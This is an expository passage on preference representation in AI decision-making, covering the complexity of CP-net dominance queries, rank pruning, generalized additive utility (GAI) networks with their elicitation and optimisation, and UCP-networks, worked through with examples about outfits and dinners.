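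| Shape of the net | Dominance queries in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Tree: each attribute has at most one parent | About n² steps |
| *Polytree*: no loops, even if the direction of the arrows is ignored | Polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic net | NP-hard |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

In a tree, the search never has to backtrack. The program repeatedly sets aside any attribute that already has its target level and no remaining children, then improves the lowest attribute that it can. For the dinners above, it changes the soup, the wine, the main course and the soup again. It changes an attribute high in the tree only when one below it can't otherwise change, so no flip is wasted. Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning with PCP-Nets*, report a later method for trees that needs only about n steps. That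 method can't write out the chain, because the chain may have about n²/4 flips.

In Susan's net, which is a polytree, the shirt has two parents, so the program has to decide which parent to change first and may reach a dead end. A more sophisticated method still takes polynomial time, but the bound that Boutilier and colleagues cite grows as n⁷ with two parents per attribute and as n⁹ with three.

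The proof of NP-completeness shows how these choices become hard. It starts from the standard hard problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". For each variable, the net has two switches, one for true and one for false, that can go from off to on but never back. For each clause, it has a lamp that can go on only when one of the clause's variables has the switch for the value that satisfies the clause on and its other switch off. Everything is off at the start and on in the target.

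Turning on a variable's first switch chooses its value, and turning on the second cancels that choice for good. All the lamps must therefore go on while each variable has at most one value, so a chain exists exactly when some set of values satisfies every clause. No lamp needs more than six parents, so limiting the number of parents to six doesn't make the problem easy.

Without such a limit, the shortest chain in an acyclic net can be exponentially long, even with two levels per attribute, so a program can't confirm a "yes" quickly by reading the chain. In 2004 Boutilier and colleagues left open whether some shorter proof always exists.

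A dominance query can be translated into a planning problem. In planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and each action is possible only under certain conditions. In the translation, the worse outcome is the start, the better one is the goal, and each improving flip is an action whose conditions are the levels of the parents, so a plan is a chain of improving flips. Boutilier and colleagues used this translation to apply planning algorithms to CP-nets.

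In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) translated planning problems into CP-nets to prove that dominance queries are PSPACE-complete when cycles are allowed, even with two levels per attribute. A program can answer such a query with modest memory because it needs to track only the current outcome and a few others, but the search may take exponentially long.

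### Cutting the search short with ranks

These are worst cases, and a program can often rule out a chain quickly. For Susan's undetermined pair, it can check the trousers alone and find that no row prefers white. Another rule, called *suffix fixing*, lists the attributes with parents first. Once the attributes at the end of the list match the target, the program stops changing them. They don't influence the attributes before them, so leaving them fixed won't make the program miss a chain.

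Laing, Thwaites and Gosling (2017), in *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets*, give each outcome a number, its *rank*, that every improving flip raises. An attribute X at its kth best level out of m, given its parents, contributes

(d + 1) × (m − k + 1)/m ÷ (the product of the numbers of levels of X's ancestors),

where d is the number of directed paths that start at X. The factor d + 1 and the division make an improvement in a parent outweigh any damage it does to the preferences over its children.

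In Susan's net, the jacket contributes 2 if it is black and 1 if it is white, and so do the trousers. The shirt has two ancestors with two levels each, so it contributes 0.25 in the right colour and 0.125 in the wrong one. This gives the following ranks:

| Jacket and trousers | Right shirt | Wrong shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Both black | 4.25 | 4.125 |
| One black, one white | 3.25 | 3.125 |
| Both white | 2.25 | 2.125 |

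Changing the jacket to black adds 1 to the rank but may make a right shirt wrong, which subtracts 0.125, so the rank rises by at least 0.875. The same is true of the trousers. Correcting the shirt adds 0.125. A chain has to change every attribute on which its two ends differ, so the rank must rise along the chain by at least the sum of the minimum gains for those attributes.

White-black-red has rank 3.125 and black-white-white has rank 3.25. They differ in all three attributes, so a chain between them would have to raise the rank by at least 1.875. The ranks differ by only 0.125, so the program can rule out a chain without searching. In the earlier search from white-white-red to black-white-white, the same calculation rules out changing the trousers first and keeps the correct first step, which is changing the jacket.

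The ranks are a tool for searching and give no information about Susan's preferences beyond what she stated. Black-white-white and white-black-white both have rank 3.25 only because the formula treats the jacket and trousers alike.

To test the method, Laing, Thwaites and Gosling generated 100 random acyclic nets of each size and asked ten random dominance queries about each. They compared rank pruning with suffix fixing and with an earlier scoring method, *penalty pruning*, and also tried every combination of the three. Rank pruning was clearly the best single method, both in the number of outcomes examined and in time. The first check alone, before any search, caught most of the queries whose answer was no:

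| | Two levels per attribute | Up to five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 3 to 10 | 3 to 8 |
| Queries | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Answer was no | 73% | 75% |
| Share of these caught by first rank check | 96% | 88% |
| Share caught by first penalty check | 86% | 74% |
| Passed the rank check, but answer was no | 10% | 28% |

The last row gives the error rate of a program that skips the search and answers yes to every query that passes the rank check. That error rate might be acceptable for suggesting an outfit, at least with two levels per attribute, but not for discarding a medical treatment.

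Adding suffix fixing significantly reduced the number of outcomes examined but not the time taken. Laing and colleagues left out some other methods, including the attribute-by-attribute check that also settles Susan's pair at once. The nets were small, with at most 1,024 outcomes in the two-level case, so the experiment provides little evidence about hard queries on large nets.

### Saying more than "all else equal"

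Some languages let people compare more pairs of outcomes by making stronger statements. A *TCP-net* adds statements that one attribute is more important than another, either always or under a condition. In one example, a traveller on a night flight cares more about getting a better seat than about flying with a preferred airline.

Suppose Susan says the jacket matters more than the trousers. A black jacket with white trousers is then better than a white jacket with black trousers if the shirt is the same. This settles three of the four open pairs, two directly and one by transitivity. The order of black-white-red and white-black-white remains undetermined, because the first has the better jacket and the second has the better trousers and the right shirt.

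Nic Wilson, one of Goldsmith's co-authors, proposed statements that name the attributes that are free to vary. Susan could say that a black jacket is better than a white one *whatever the trousers and shirt*. That settles every pair:

| What Susan says about the jacket | Pairs settled, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Black is better, all else equal | 24 |
| Black is better, all else equal, and the jacket matters more than the trousers | 27 |
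| Black is better, whatever the trousers and shirt | 28 |

The third statement also commits her to preferring black-white-red, with its clashing shirt, to white-black-white. She may not have meant that. Strong statements can also contradict each other. If she adds that black trousers are better whatever the jacket and shirt, black-white-white is both better and worse than white-black-white. Dominance queries are at least as hard for TCP-nets as for CP-nets in the worst case, because a CP-net is a TCP-net without importance statements.

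A *lexicographic preference tree* makes comparison easy by also ordering the attributes by importance. It starts with the most important attribute and a ranking of its levels. Each branch then leads to the next most important attribute, which can differ between branches. To compare two outcomes, a program follows the tree to the first attribute on which they differ and picks the outcome with the higher-ranked level. This takes at most n steps, and if every branch includes all the attributes, the program can rank any two outcomes.

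The drawback is that later attributes can never make up for a loss on an earlier one. If the tenant's tree starts with the lowest rent, it ranks the $900 flat in the suburb above Riverside even if Riverside costs $901. A tree also can't represent the diner who cares most about matching the wine to the soup, because it would have to rank both dinners with the preferred level of its first attribute above the other two.

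### When the tables themselves are uncertain

If the robot is unsure what Susan prefers, it can use a *PCP-net*, which replaces each row's ranking with probabilities for the possible rankings. Drawing one ranking for each row produces an ordinary CP-net. The answer to a dominance query is the total probability of the nets in which the first outcome is better.

Suppose the robot thinks Susan prefers a black jacket with probability 0.9 and black trousers with probability 0.8. The probability that black-black-red is better than white-white-red is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The reverse has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With the remaining probability of 0.26, she prefers black for one garment and white for the other, and the CP-net doesn't determine which outcome is better.

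Exact probabilities are hard to compute because this requires answering a separate dominance query for each of the many possible nets. Cornelio and colleagues propose a faster method that returns an interval containing the true probability. They also note that the probabilities can represent, for example, one person's changing preferences or the shares of a population with different preferences.

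A PCP-net can misstate the share of a population that prefers one outcome to another, because it draws the preference in each row independently. If half of a shop's customers prefer black for both garments and the other half prefer white for both, then half of them prefer the black pair to the white one. Each garment's table would give black a probability of 0.5, but the PCP-net would give a probability of only 0.25 that the black pair is preferred.

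### Silence about a pair

Susan never said whether white trousers are worse than a white jacket, so a robot that ranked the four undetermined pairs would be guessing. Leaving them undetermined accurately reflects what she has said. But the net looks the same whether nobody has asked her, she has thought about it and can't decide, or she has a firm view. She can tell the robot that she would rather wear the black jacket with the white trousers than the white jacket with the black trousers, but the CP-net language can't express that answer, because each row compares outcomes that differ in only one attribute.

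Undetermined pairs are common, at least in random nets. In the experiment with two levels per attribute, the first outcome was better in 27 percent of the queries, and the two outcomes were identical in 3 percent. Since the pairs were random, the second outcome was probably better about as often as the first. That leaves about 43 percent undetermined. A similar calculation gives about 50 percent for nets with up to five levels. These figures are only a rough guide, because people's nets may have fewer arrows than random ones.

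An acyclic net always identifies the best outcome, so if that outcome is available, no comparison is needed. If it isn't, a program can discard every option that another available option dominates. If more than one option is left, the net doesn't determine which of any two is better, so it can't help with the final choice. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking the customer for further preferences until the shortlist is small enough. For Susan, one question about the jacket and trousers might do, as long as the robot can store her answer.

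## Splitting a utility function into overlapping parts

A utility function gives every outfit a number, so it could record Susan's preference for the black jacket with the white trousers. But the compact forms covered earlier (additive, multiplicative and multilinear) all require each attribute to be utility independent of the rest, so they don't fit someone whose preference for one item reverses when another item changes.

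Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz's *GAI-Networks* describes a diner who chooses a main course, a wine and a dessert. The diner cares most about matching the wine to the course, with red for meat and white for fish. The next priority is to have meat rather than fish. The last is to have ice cream after meat and cake after fish.

No additive function fits these preferences. With red wine and ice cream the diner prefers meat to fish, so meat would need a higher number than fish. With white wine and ice cream the diner prefers fish, so fish would need the higher number. But the wine and the dessert have nothing to do with each other once the diner has settled on a main course. Two small tables that share the main course can therefore represent the preferences. They stand side by side here:

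| | Red wine | White wine | Ice cream | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

A dinner's utility is its wine entry plus its dessert entry, both from the row for its main course. Meat with white wine and ice cream gets 2 + 1 = 3, and fish with the same wine and dessert gets 4 + 0 = 4. The eight dinners get the numbers from 0 to 7, in an order that fits everything the diner said.

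If A is the wine, B the main course and C the dessert, then

u(A, B, C) = f₁(A, B) + f₂(B, C).

With two levels per attribute, splitting the function doesn't reduce the number of entries, since the two tables have eight in total and there are only eight dinners. With ten levels per attribute, the two tables have 100 entries each, or 200 in all, while a full list would have 1,000.

### The lottery test

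Suppose the diner's numbers also rank lotteries. The *marginal distribution* of a group of attributes gives the probability of each combination of their levels, whatever the levels of the other attributes. Groups of attributes satisfy *generalized additive independence* (GAI) if the diner is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginal distribution on every group. Additive independence is the same condition for groups that don't overlap.

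Each of these lotteries has two equally likely results:

| Lottery | Possible dinners | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| P | Meat, red, ice cream (7) or meat, white, cake (2) | 4.5 |
| Q | Meat, red, cake (6) or meat, white, ice cream (3) | 4.5 |
| R | Meat, red, ice cream (7) or fish, white, ice cream (4) | 5.5 |
| S | Meat, white, ice cream (3) or fish, red, ice cream (0) | 1.5 |

P and Q both give meat for certain, with a 50 percent chance of each wine and of each dessert. They have the same joint distribution over wine and course, and the same one over course and dessert, so GAI requires the diner to be indifferent between them. R and S also match on each single attribute, but the wine always suits the course in R and never does in S. Additive independence would require the diner to be indifferent between R and S. GAI doesn't, because the two lotteries have different joint distributions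 over wine and course.

The central theorem is that groups pass this test exactly when u is a sum of functions, one for each group. If u is such a sum, its expected value is the sum of the expected values of the parts, and each of these depends only on the marginal distribution of its own group. For the converse with the groups AB and BC, choose reference levels a⁰ and c⁰. Compare an even chance of (a, b, c) or (a⁰, b, c⁰) with an even chance of (a, b, c⁰) or (a⁰, b, c). The marginal distributions match, so

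u(a, b, c) + u(a⁰, b, c⁰) = u(a, b, c⁰) + u(a⁰, b, c),

and therefore

u(a, b, c) = u(a, b, c⁰) + [u(a⁰, b, c) − u(a⁰, b, c⁰)].

The first term depends only on A and B, and the bracket depends only on B and C.

Bacchus and Grove proved the general case by treating each group as one large attribute whose levels are combinations. The large attributes don't overlap, but only some of their combinations make sense, because two groups must agree on any attribute they share. Fishburn had already proved a theorem on additive independence that covers restricted sets of outcomes like this one. Bacchus and Grove wrote that they hadn't seen GAI defined before, but *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) traces it to Fishburn's 1967 work, where it had a different name.

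The sum also makes expected utility easier to calculate. With ten levels per attribute, an analyst needs the 200 marginal probabilities of the two groups instead of the probabilities of all 1,000 outcomes. A multiplicative function has few constants, but it still requires all 1,000 probabilities.

Any utility function satisfies GAI if one group contains every attribute, so the condition helps only when the groups are small. In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, Gonzales and Perny (2005) think it unreasonable to question a person about groups of more than three attributes.

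### Finding the groups with a graph

Few people could say whether they would be indifferent between all lotteries that match on a dozen overlapping groups of attributes. Bacchus and Grove suggest a simpler judgement, which divides the attributes into three sets, X, Y and Z. X and Y are *conditionally additively independent* given Z if they are additively independent whenever Z is held fixed. This is equivalent to u = f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y). Wine and dessert are conditionally additively independent given the main course, which is why the diner is indifferent between P and Q.

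The analyst draws the graph with a node for each attribute and a line between every two attributes unless they are conditionally additively independent given all the others. The dinner's graph is a chain from wine to main course to dessert. A set Z *separates* X from Y if every path between them passes through Z. Bacchus and Grove prove that, for every utility function, Z separates X from Y in this graph exactly when X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z. Undirected graphs of probabilistic independence don't always have this property.

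One way to see why is to fix a reference outcome and write u as a constant plus one interaction term for each set of attributes, where a term is zero whenever any of its attributes is at its reference level. This expansion is unique. A line joins two attributes exactly when some non-zero term contains both. If X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z, no non-zero term contains attributes from both, so no line joins X to Y and every path between them goes through Z. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

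The analyst can therefore test attributes in pairs. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, though each test has to hold at every level of the other eight attributes. The groups are then the graph's maximal *cliques*, sets in which every two attributes are connected by a line and to which no other attribute can be added without breaking this rule.

The graph can make the groups larger than necessary. Suppose u = f(A, B) + g(B, C) + h(A, C). Every pair interacts, so the graph is a triangle and all three attributes form one clique. If each attribute has ten levels, the analyst would fill in a table of 1,000 entries when three tables with 300 entries in total would be enough. This happens because the lines show which pairs interact, but not whether all three also interact jointly.

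### Why a single entry has no meaning

The diner's two tables are not the only ones that give the right totals. Add 5 to both wine entries for fish and subtract 5 from both dessert entries for fish:

| | Red wine | White wine | Ice cream | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish | 5 | 9 | −5 | −4 |

All eight dinners have the same utility as before. But the entry for fish with white wine has risen from 4 to 9, so it is now higher than the 6 for meat with red instead of lower. Neither table of wine entries therefore shows which of the two combinations the diner prefers. Only differences within a row are fixed, such as the 4 points by which red exceeds white with meat.

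*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* gives a formula of Fishburn's by which all equivalent versions differ only by constants and by amounts moved between groups through the attributes they share. Here, the analyst could move one amount for meat and another for fish. If each attribute has ten levels, the tables have 200 entries. Ten such transfers are possible, one for each level of the shared attribute, so only 190 numbers are independent, or 188 after setting the zero and unit of the scale.

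Overlapping groups make it hard to ask a person for the entries. With an additive function, the analyst can ask about one attribute and ignore the rest. In an example from Gonzales and Perny, a person always ranks three levels of an attribute in the same order, whatever the other attributes are. The analyst asks what probability of getting the best level, with the worst level otherwise, would make a gamble as good as getting the middle level for certain. The right answer is 0.505, 0.467 or 0.519, depending on the level of a neighbouring attribute, so the question has no single right answer unless it specifies that level.

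Gonzales and Perny therefore describe complete outcomes in every question and keep the questions manageable by changing only a few attributes at a time. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, object that people have trouble considering more than five or six attributes at once. They propose mentioning only the attributes that could affect the answer.

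### Local questions and a reference outcome

Their method starts from a reference outcome, which can be the worst one or something familiar. Suppose the diner usually orders fish, white wine and cake. The equation from the proof above then gives one particular pair of tables, the *canonical form*:

| | Red wine | White wine | Ice cream | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fish | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

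Each wine entry now represents the utility of a complete dinner that ends with cake, and each dessert entry represents the change in utility from replacing the cake.

The same idea works for any two overlapping groups. Write x[I] for the outcome that has the levels of x on the attributes in I and reference levels elsewhere. Then

u(x) = u(x[I₁]) + u(x[I₂]) − u(x[I₁ ∩ I₂]),

where I₁ ∩ I₂ contains the attributes in both groups. For meat, red wine and ice cream, this is the utility with cake instead of ice cream (6), plus the utility with white wine instead of red (3), minus the utility with both replacements (2), which makes 7. With more groups, the formula adds the utilities for the single groups, subtracts those for the overlaps of two groups, adds those for the overlaps of three, and so on.

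To fill in the wine table, the analyst asks *local questions*, in which the dessert must stay fixed at cake because it shares a group with the main course. If the diner also chose a hot drink to suit the dessert, the analyst could leave the drink out, because it would add the same amount to every option. Braziunas and Boutilier call the attributes that must be fixed the *conditioning set*. For a given group, this set contains every attribute outside the group that shares another group with one of the group's members.

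With cake for dessert, the best combination is meat with red wine and the worst is fish with red wine. The analyst asks the diner to consider a gamble that gives either the best combination or the worst, and to say what chance of the best would make the gamble as good as getting fish with white wine for certain. The diner should say 80 percent, since 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, the utility of fish with white wine. For meat with white wine, the answer should be 20 percent.

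These answers rate each combination on a scale from 0 for the worst in its group to 1 for the best. To put the groups on a common scale, the analyst also needs *global questions*, which compare complete outcomes with the best and worst outcomes overall. The best dinner is meat with red wine and ice cream, and the worst is fish with red wine and ice cream. The diner should find meat with red wine and cake as good as a gamble with a 6/7 chance (about 86 percent) of the best dinner and a 1/7 chance of the worst. For fish with red wine and cake, the chance of the best dinner should be 1/7. The second group's best and worst combinations are fish with cake and meat with cake, both with white wine. The first group's answers already imply utilities of 5 and 2 for these, so asking about them serves as a check.

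In general, m groups need 2m global questions, or m if the reference outcome is also the worst. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on a model of car rental with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. The model has 13 groups of up to five attributes and 378 parameters, so at most 26 questions have to describe a complete car. In simulations, fewer than 40 local questions were enough to cut the largest possible loss from a wrong choice from 0.30 to 0.05, but only strategies with global questions could bring it to zero. The simulated customers never made mistakes, and the program knew the groups in advance, though finding them by questioning real customers could be the harder part.

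The canonical form has its own critics. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* points out that the parts depend on the order in which the analyst lists the groups, and gives the example

u = x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂),

where no attribute is ever below zero. Raising any attribute never lowers u. But with a reference outcome of zero on everything and one ordering of the groups, the canonical parts are 2x₂, x₁(x₃ + 1) and −min(x₁, x₂), and the last one falls as x₁ and x₂ rise together. Someone who looked at that part alone would think that improvements made things worse. The answers to local questions keep their meaning, but the parts calculated from them can be misleading to read.

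The analyst can fix this problem if each group contains at most two attributes, each attribute has finitely many levels, and a better level of one attribute never lowers utility, whatever the levels of the others. In that case, the analyst can always choose parts that are never negative and never decrease as an attribute improves. The analyst can then check each small table separately, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of attributes instead of exponentially. The diner's function fails the third condition because the preference between meat and fish reverses with the wine.

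### Finding the best outcome

To compare two dinners, a program only has to add up each dinner's entries in these tables. Finding the best of all dinners is harder, because the tables' highest entries may be for different main courses. In the version with 5 points moved, the highest wine entry is 9, for fish with white wine, and the highest dessert entry is 1, for meat with ice cream. They add up to 10, but no dinner can combine them, because each dinner has only one main course.

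*Variable elimination* avoids this by removing one attribute at a time. With the original tables, it works as follows:

1. Only the first table involves wine. For each main course, record the best wine and its entry: red with meat (6) and white with fish (4).
2. Do the same for dessert: ice cream with meat (1) and cake with fish (1).
3. Add the results for each main course. Meat gets 7 and fish gets 5, so choose meat.
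4. Look up the choices recorded for meat: red wine and ice cream.

The method is exact because, once the main course is fixed, the choice of wine can't affect the dessert entry. With ten levels per attribute, the program reads 200 entries and compares ten sums instead of comparing 1,000 dinners. The savings grow quickly in longer chains. A chain of ten attributes with five levels each needs nine tables with a total of 225 entries, instead of one table with almost ten million.

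In *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, Gonzales and Perny work through a less regular case with eight attributes, in which 37 table entries represent the utilities of 1,440 outcomes. The best outcome has a utility of 44. The highest entries from each table add up to 49, but no outcome achieves that total.

### Why the cost depends on the graph

When a program eliminates an attribute, it must record that attribute's best level for every combination of its neighbours' levels. An attribute at the end of a chain has only one neighbour, but each attribute in a ring of four, A–B–C–D–A, has two. If every attribute has ten levels, eliminating A requires comparing 1,000 combinations of A, B and D and produces a new table linking B and D.

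The order of elimination also affects the amount of computation. Suppose the main course interacts with ten other attributes that don't interact with one another, and all eleven have ten levels. If the program eliminates the main course first, it has to build a table over the other ten, with 10 billion entries. If it eliminates the main course last, it reads only ten tables of 100 entries each.

A program can organise the calculation by adding lines to the graph until its cliques can be arranged in a tree, then passing results from the outer cliques inwards. Gonzales, Perny and Dubus use this method in *Decision Making with Multiple Objectives using GAI networks* to build a single tree for several people whose utility functions have different groups. With one utility function, the amount of computation is roughly the sum of the sizes of the tables for all the cliques. This grows exponentially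 with the number of attributes in the largest clique, so a graph with many interlocking rings can require a lot of computation even if every original table covers only two attributes.

Limits on what is available can create such rings. Suppose the restaurant won't serve red wine with ice cream. The program can add a third table with 0 for each allowed combination of wine and dessert and −∞ for the forbidden one. The best dinner is then meat with red wine and cake, with a total utility of 6. But the new table links wine to dessert and turns the chain into a triangle, so the program has to consider all three attributes together.

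Gonzales and colleagues measured this effect on randomly generated problems, with 50 of each kind. The times are averages for finding the best outcome on an ordinary computer of the period:

| Attributes and levels | Tables in the utility function | Constraints added | Time without constraints | Time with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with 2 levels | 5, over 4 attributes each | 5 | 8 ms | 28 ms |
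| 35 with 5 levels | 30, over 2 each | 30 | 2 ms | 65 ms |
| 15 with 10 levels | 20, over 2 each | 20 | 4 ms | 1,272 ms |
| 30 with 5 levels | 5, over 4 each | 5 | 40 ms | 2,553 ms |

Finding several good outcomes took little longer than finding the best one. In the third kind of problem, the program took 1,272 milliseconds to find the best outcome under constraints and 1,365 to list the best 100. After finding the best outcome, it groups the others by the first clique in which they differ from it, then reuses most of its earlier calculations to find the best in each group.

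Each of these constraints involved only a few attributes. But a limit on the total price of a dinner involves every item that costs money, so a program that stored it as a single table would need an entry for every combination of those items.

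## UCP-networks, which add utilities to a CP-net

A CP-net makes the best outcome easy to find but may not determine which of two outcomes is preferred. Overlapping tables of numbers rank every pair of outcomes, but finding the best outcome can take a lot of computation. In 2001 Boutilier and colleagues proposed UCP-networks, which avoid both problems by restricting the numbers the tables can contain.

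### The soup and wine tables

A *UCP-network* for a utility function u is an acyclic directed graph with a table of numbers for each attribute. The table for attribute Xᵢ has an entry for each level of Xᵢ under each combination of levels of its parents, Uᵢ. There are two requirements:

1. The entries add up to the utility: u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f₁(X₁, U₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ, Uₙ).
2. The graph is a valid CP-net for the preferences that u implies. With an attribute's parents fixed, the ranking of its levels doesn't depend on any other attribute.

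A UCP-network is therefore a generalized additive utility function in which each group consists of an attribute and its parents.

For the first diner, suppose fish soup is worth 5 and vegetable soup 0. A wine that matches the soup is worth 2 and the other wine 0. The last column below shows what happens if fish soup is worth only 1.

| Dinner | Fish soup worth 5 | Fish soup worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
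| Fish soup, white wine | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Fish soup, red wine | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Vegetable soup, red wine | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Vegetable soup, white wine | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

When fish soup is worth 5, it scores higher than the other soup whichever wine is served (7 against 0 with white, 5 against 2 with red). The soup preference doesn't depend on the wine, so the tables form a UCP-network.

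When fish soup is worth 1, it is still the better soup if the wine is white (3 against 0), but vegetable soup is better if the wine is red (2 against 1). The soup preference now depends on the wine, so a graph with a single arrow from soup to wine is no longer a valid CP-net. The numbers still define a utility function, which ranks the dinners in the same order as the second diner, who cares more about matching the wine to the soup than about which soup it is.

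The analyst could drop the soup table and get the same totals by adding 5 to both wine entries for fish soup. Boutilier and colleagues keep the tables separate so that each one can show how the person ranks a single attribute's levels, given the levels of its parents. Entries in ordinary overlapping tables can't be read this way on their own.

### When a parent dominates its children

When the wine is red, switching from vegetable soup to fish gains 5 points in the soup table and loses 2 in the wine table. The switch is an improvement as long as the gain is larger than the loss.

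The same reasoning works for any attribute X. Let p be the levels of its parents, and let x₁ and x₂ be two of its levels, with x₁ higher in X's table. Write yᵢ for the level of the ith child and zᵢ for the levels of that child's other parents. If two outcomes differ only in X, every table cancels except those of X and its children, so the utility with x₁ minus the utility with x₂ is

[f_X(x₁, p) − f_X(x₂, p)] − Σᵢ [fᵢ(yᵢ, x₂, zᵢ) − fᵢ(yᵢ, x₁, zᵢ)].

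The first bracket is the gain in X's own table, and the sum is the total loss in the children's tables. X *dominates its children* if the gain is at least as large as the loss for every combination of levels of the children and their other parents.

If every attribute dominates its children, x₁ is always at least as good as x₂, as the attribute's table indicates. If the loss exceeds the gain for some combination, x₂ is better there and the table's ranking is wrong. Domination is therefore necessary and sufficient for the tables to rank each attribute's levels correctly.

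When a variable has several children, the losses add up. If the diner also wants a matching bread, worth 2 points, a value of 3 for fish soup would exceed the loss on either the wine or the bread, but not on both together. Fish soup with red wine and brown bread would get 3, and vegetable soup with the same wine and bread would get 4, so fish soup must be worth more than 4.

Boutilier and colleagues also accept a gain that equals the loss, which can produce ties. If fish soup is worth 2 and there is no bread, the diner prefers fish soup when the wine is white but is indifferent between the soups when it is red. *Hard and soft constraints for reasoning about qualitative conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Prestwich and colleagues, 2006) rules out such ties by requiring the gain to be strictly larger.

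A graph can also be a valid CP-net when domination fails, if a table misstates the person's ranking. Suppose the soup table gives fish soup 0 and vegetable soup 1. With fish soup, white wine has 5 and red has 4. With vegetable soup, red has 2 and white has 0. Fish soup then totals 5 with white and 4 with red, while vegetable soup totals 3 with red and 1 with white. Fish soup is better with either wine, but the soup table ranks it second, so a program that chose the soup from that table would pick the wrong one. Subtracting 4 from both wine entries for fish soup and adding 4 to its entry in the soup table corrects the ranking without changing the totals.

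### A quicker test

Checking domination exactly can take a long time, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of children and their other parents. Boutilier and colleagues offer a simpler test. *Minspan(X)* is the smallest difference between two levels of X in any row of its table, and *Maxspan(Y)* is the largest difference in any row of Y's table. The graph passes if, for every attribute X,

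Minspan(X) ≥ the sum of Maxspan(Y) over all the children Y of X.

In the first diner's network, soup has a Minspan of 5 and wine has a Maxspan of 2, so the network passes the test. Checking this takes time polynomial in the number of table entries.

Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2014), in *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities*, apply the test to a holiday. The location affects the preferred length of stay and means of transport, with Maxspans of 0.8 and 0.7. In winter, France is worth 4.0, Turkey 2.5 and the Netherlands 0.9. The smallest difference, between France and Turkey, is 1.5, which only just covers 0.8 + 0.7. (The paper gives 1.6, the difference between Turkey and the Netherlands.)

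As Boutilier and colleagues state it, the test can pass tables that don't form a UCP-network. Suppose fish soup is worth 3 and vegetable soup 0. With fish soup, white wine is worth 2 and red 0, but with vegetable soup, red is worth 4 and white 2. The test compares 3 with 2 and passes. But fish soup scores higher with white wine, 5 to 2, and vegetable soup scores higher with red, 4 to 3. The test uses only the differences within rows, so it doesn't account for the wine values running from 2 to 4 with vegetable soup but only from 0 to 2 with fish soup.

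The analyst can prevent this by making the lowest entry in every row of a child's table the same, for example zero. Here, that means moving the extra 2 points to the soup table's entry for vegetable soup. The difference between the soups is then 1, which is less than 2, so the test correctly fails.

### Preferences that don't fit

Some utility functions have no UCP-network on the original attributes. One is the earlier example of two parts that only work as a pair, with u(ab) = 9, u(ab̄) = 1, u(āb) = 2 and u(āb̄) = 8. The preference over each part depends on the other, so each would have to be a parent of the other, which an acyclic graph doesn't allow.

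The diner ordering a main course, wine and dessert has the same problem, because the preferences over the course and the wine depend on each other. Two small overlapping tables were enough to represent this diner's preferences, but no UCP-network on the three attributes can represent them.

Clustering the course and wine into one attribute solves the problem. The new attribute has four levels: meat with red is worth 6, fish with white 4, meat with white 2 and fish with red 0. Dessert is its child, with 1 point for ice cream after meat or cake after fish. Any two of its parent's levels differ by at least 2 points, so the parent dominates dessert.

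But the dessert table has a row for each of the four combinations of course and wine, although the wine has no effect on dessert. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 entries for eight possible dinners. With ten levels per attribute, the clustered network has 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 entries, compared with 200 in the overlapping tables and 1,000 in a full list. A program can save space by using the same row for every wine, but it still needs the 100 entries for course and wine.

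Even without reversals, the analyst may have to merge tables to fit the arrows. A sum of overlapping tables fits the layout of a UCP-network if the attributes can be listed so that each table has a different last attribute, which then becomes the child of the others in its table. The function f(A, B) + g(B, C) + h(A, C) doesn't meet this condition, because whichever attribute is listed last is also last in two tables. The analyst has to combine those two into one table over all three attributes.

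### Comparing outcomes and finding the best

To compare two outcomes, a program adds up their entries. In Susan's network, suppose a black jacket is worth 2.5, black trousers 2, and the right colour of shirt 1, with 0 for the alternatives. The four outfits whose order her CP-net left partly open get these totals:

| Jacket, trousers, shirt | Jacket worth 2.5 | Jacket worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, white | 3.5 | 5 |
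| White, black, white | 3 | 3 |
| Black, white, red | 2.5 | 4 |
| White, black, red | 2 | 2 |

Both columns satisfy the same CP-net. Susan would give up the black jacket to avoid a clashing shirt if the jacket is worth 2.5, but not if it is worth 4.

The program finds the best outcome with the same forward sweep as for a CP-net. Domination guarantees that a choice near the top of the network never has to change because of a choice further down.

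| Model | Comparing two outcomes | Finding the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic CP-net | Search for improving flips, NP-hard in general; may be undetermined | Forward sweep |
| Overlapping tables | Add the entries | Variable elimination; cost depends on the graph |
| UCP-network | Add the entries | Forward sweep |

Preference models rarely make both questions easy to answer. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, note that comparing outcomes or finding the best one is NP-hard for many preference models. This makes these models difficult to use in programs that help a customer configure a product in real time.

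Suppose 100 attributes with five levels each form a ten-by-ten grid, and the preference over each attribute depends on the ones above it and to its left. Variable elimination, in any order, would build a table with at least 5¹⁰ entries, or almost ten million. A forward sweep would make 100 choices, each among five numbers.

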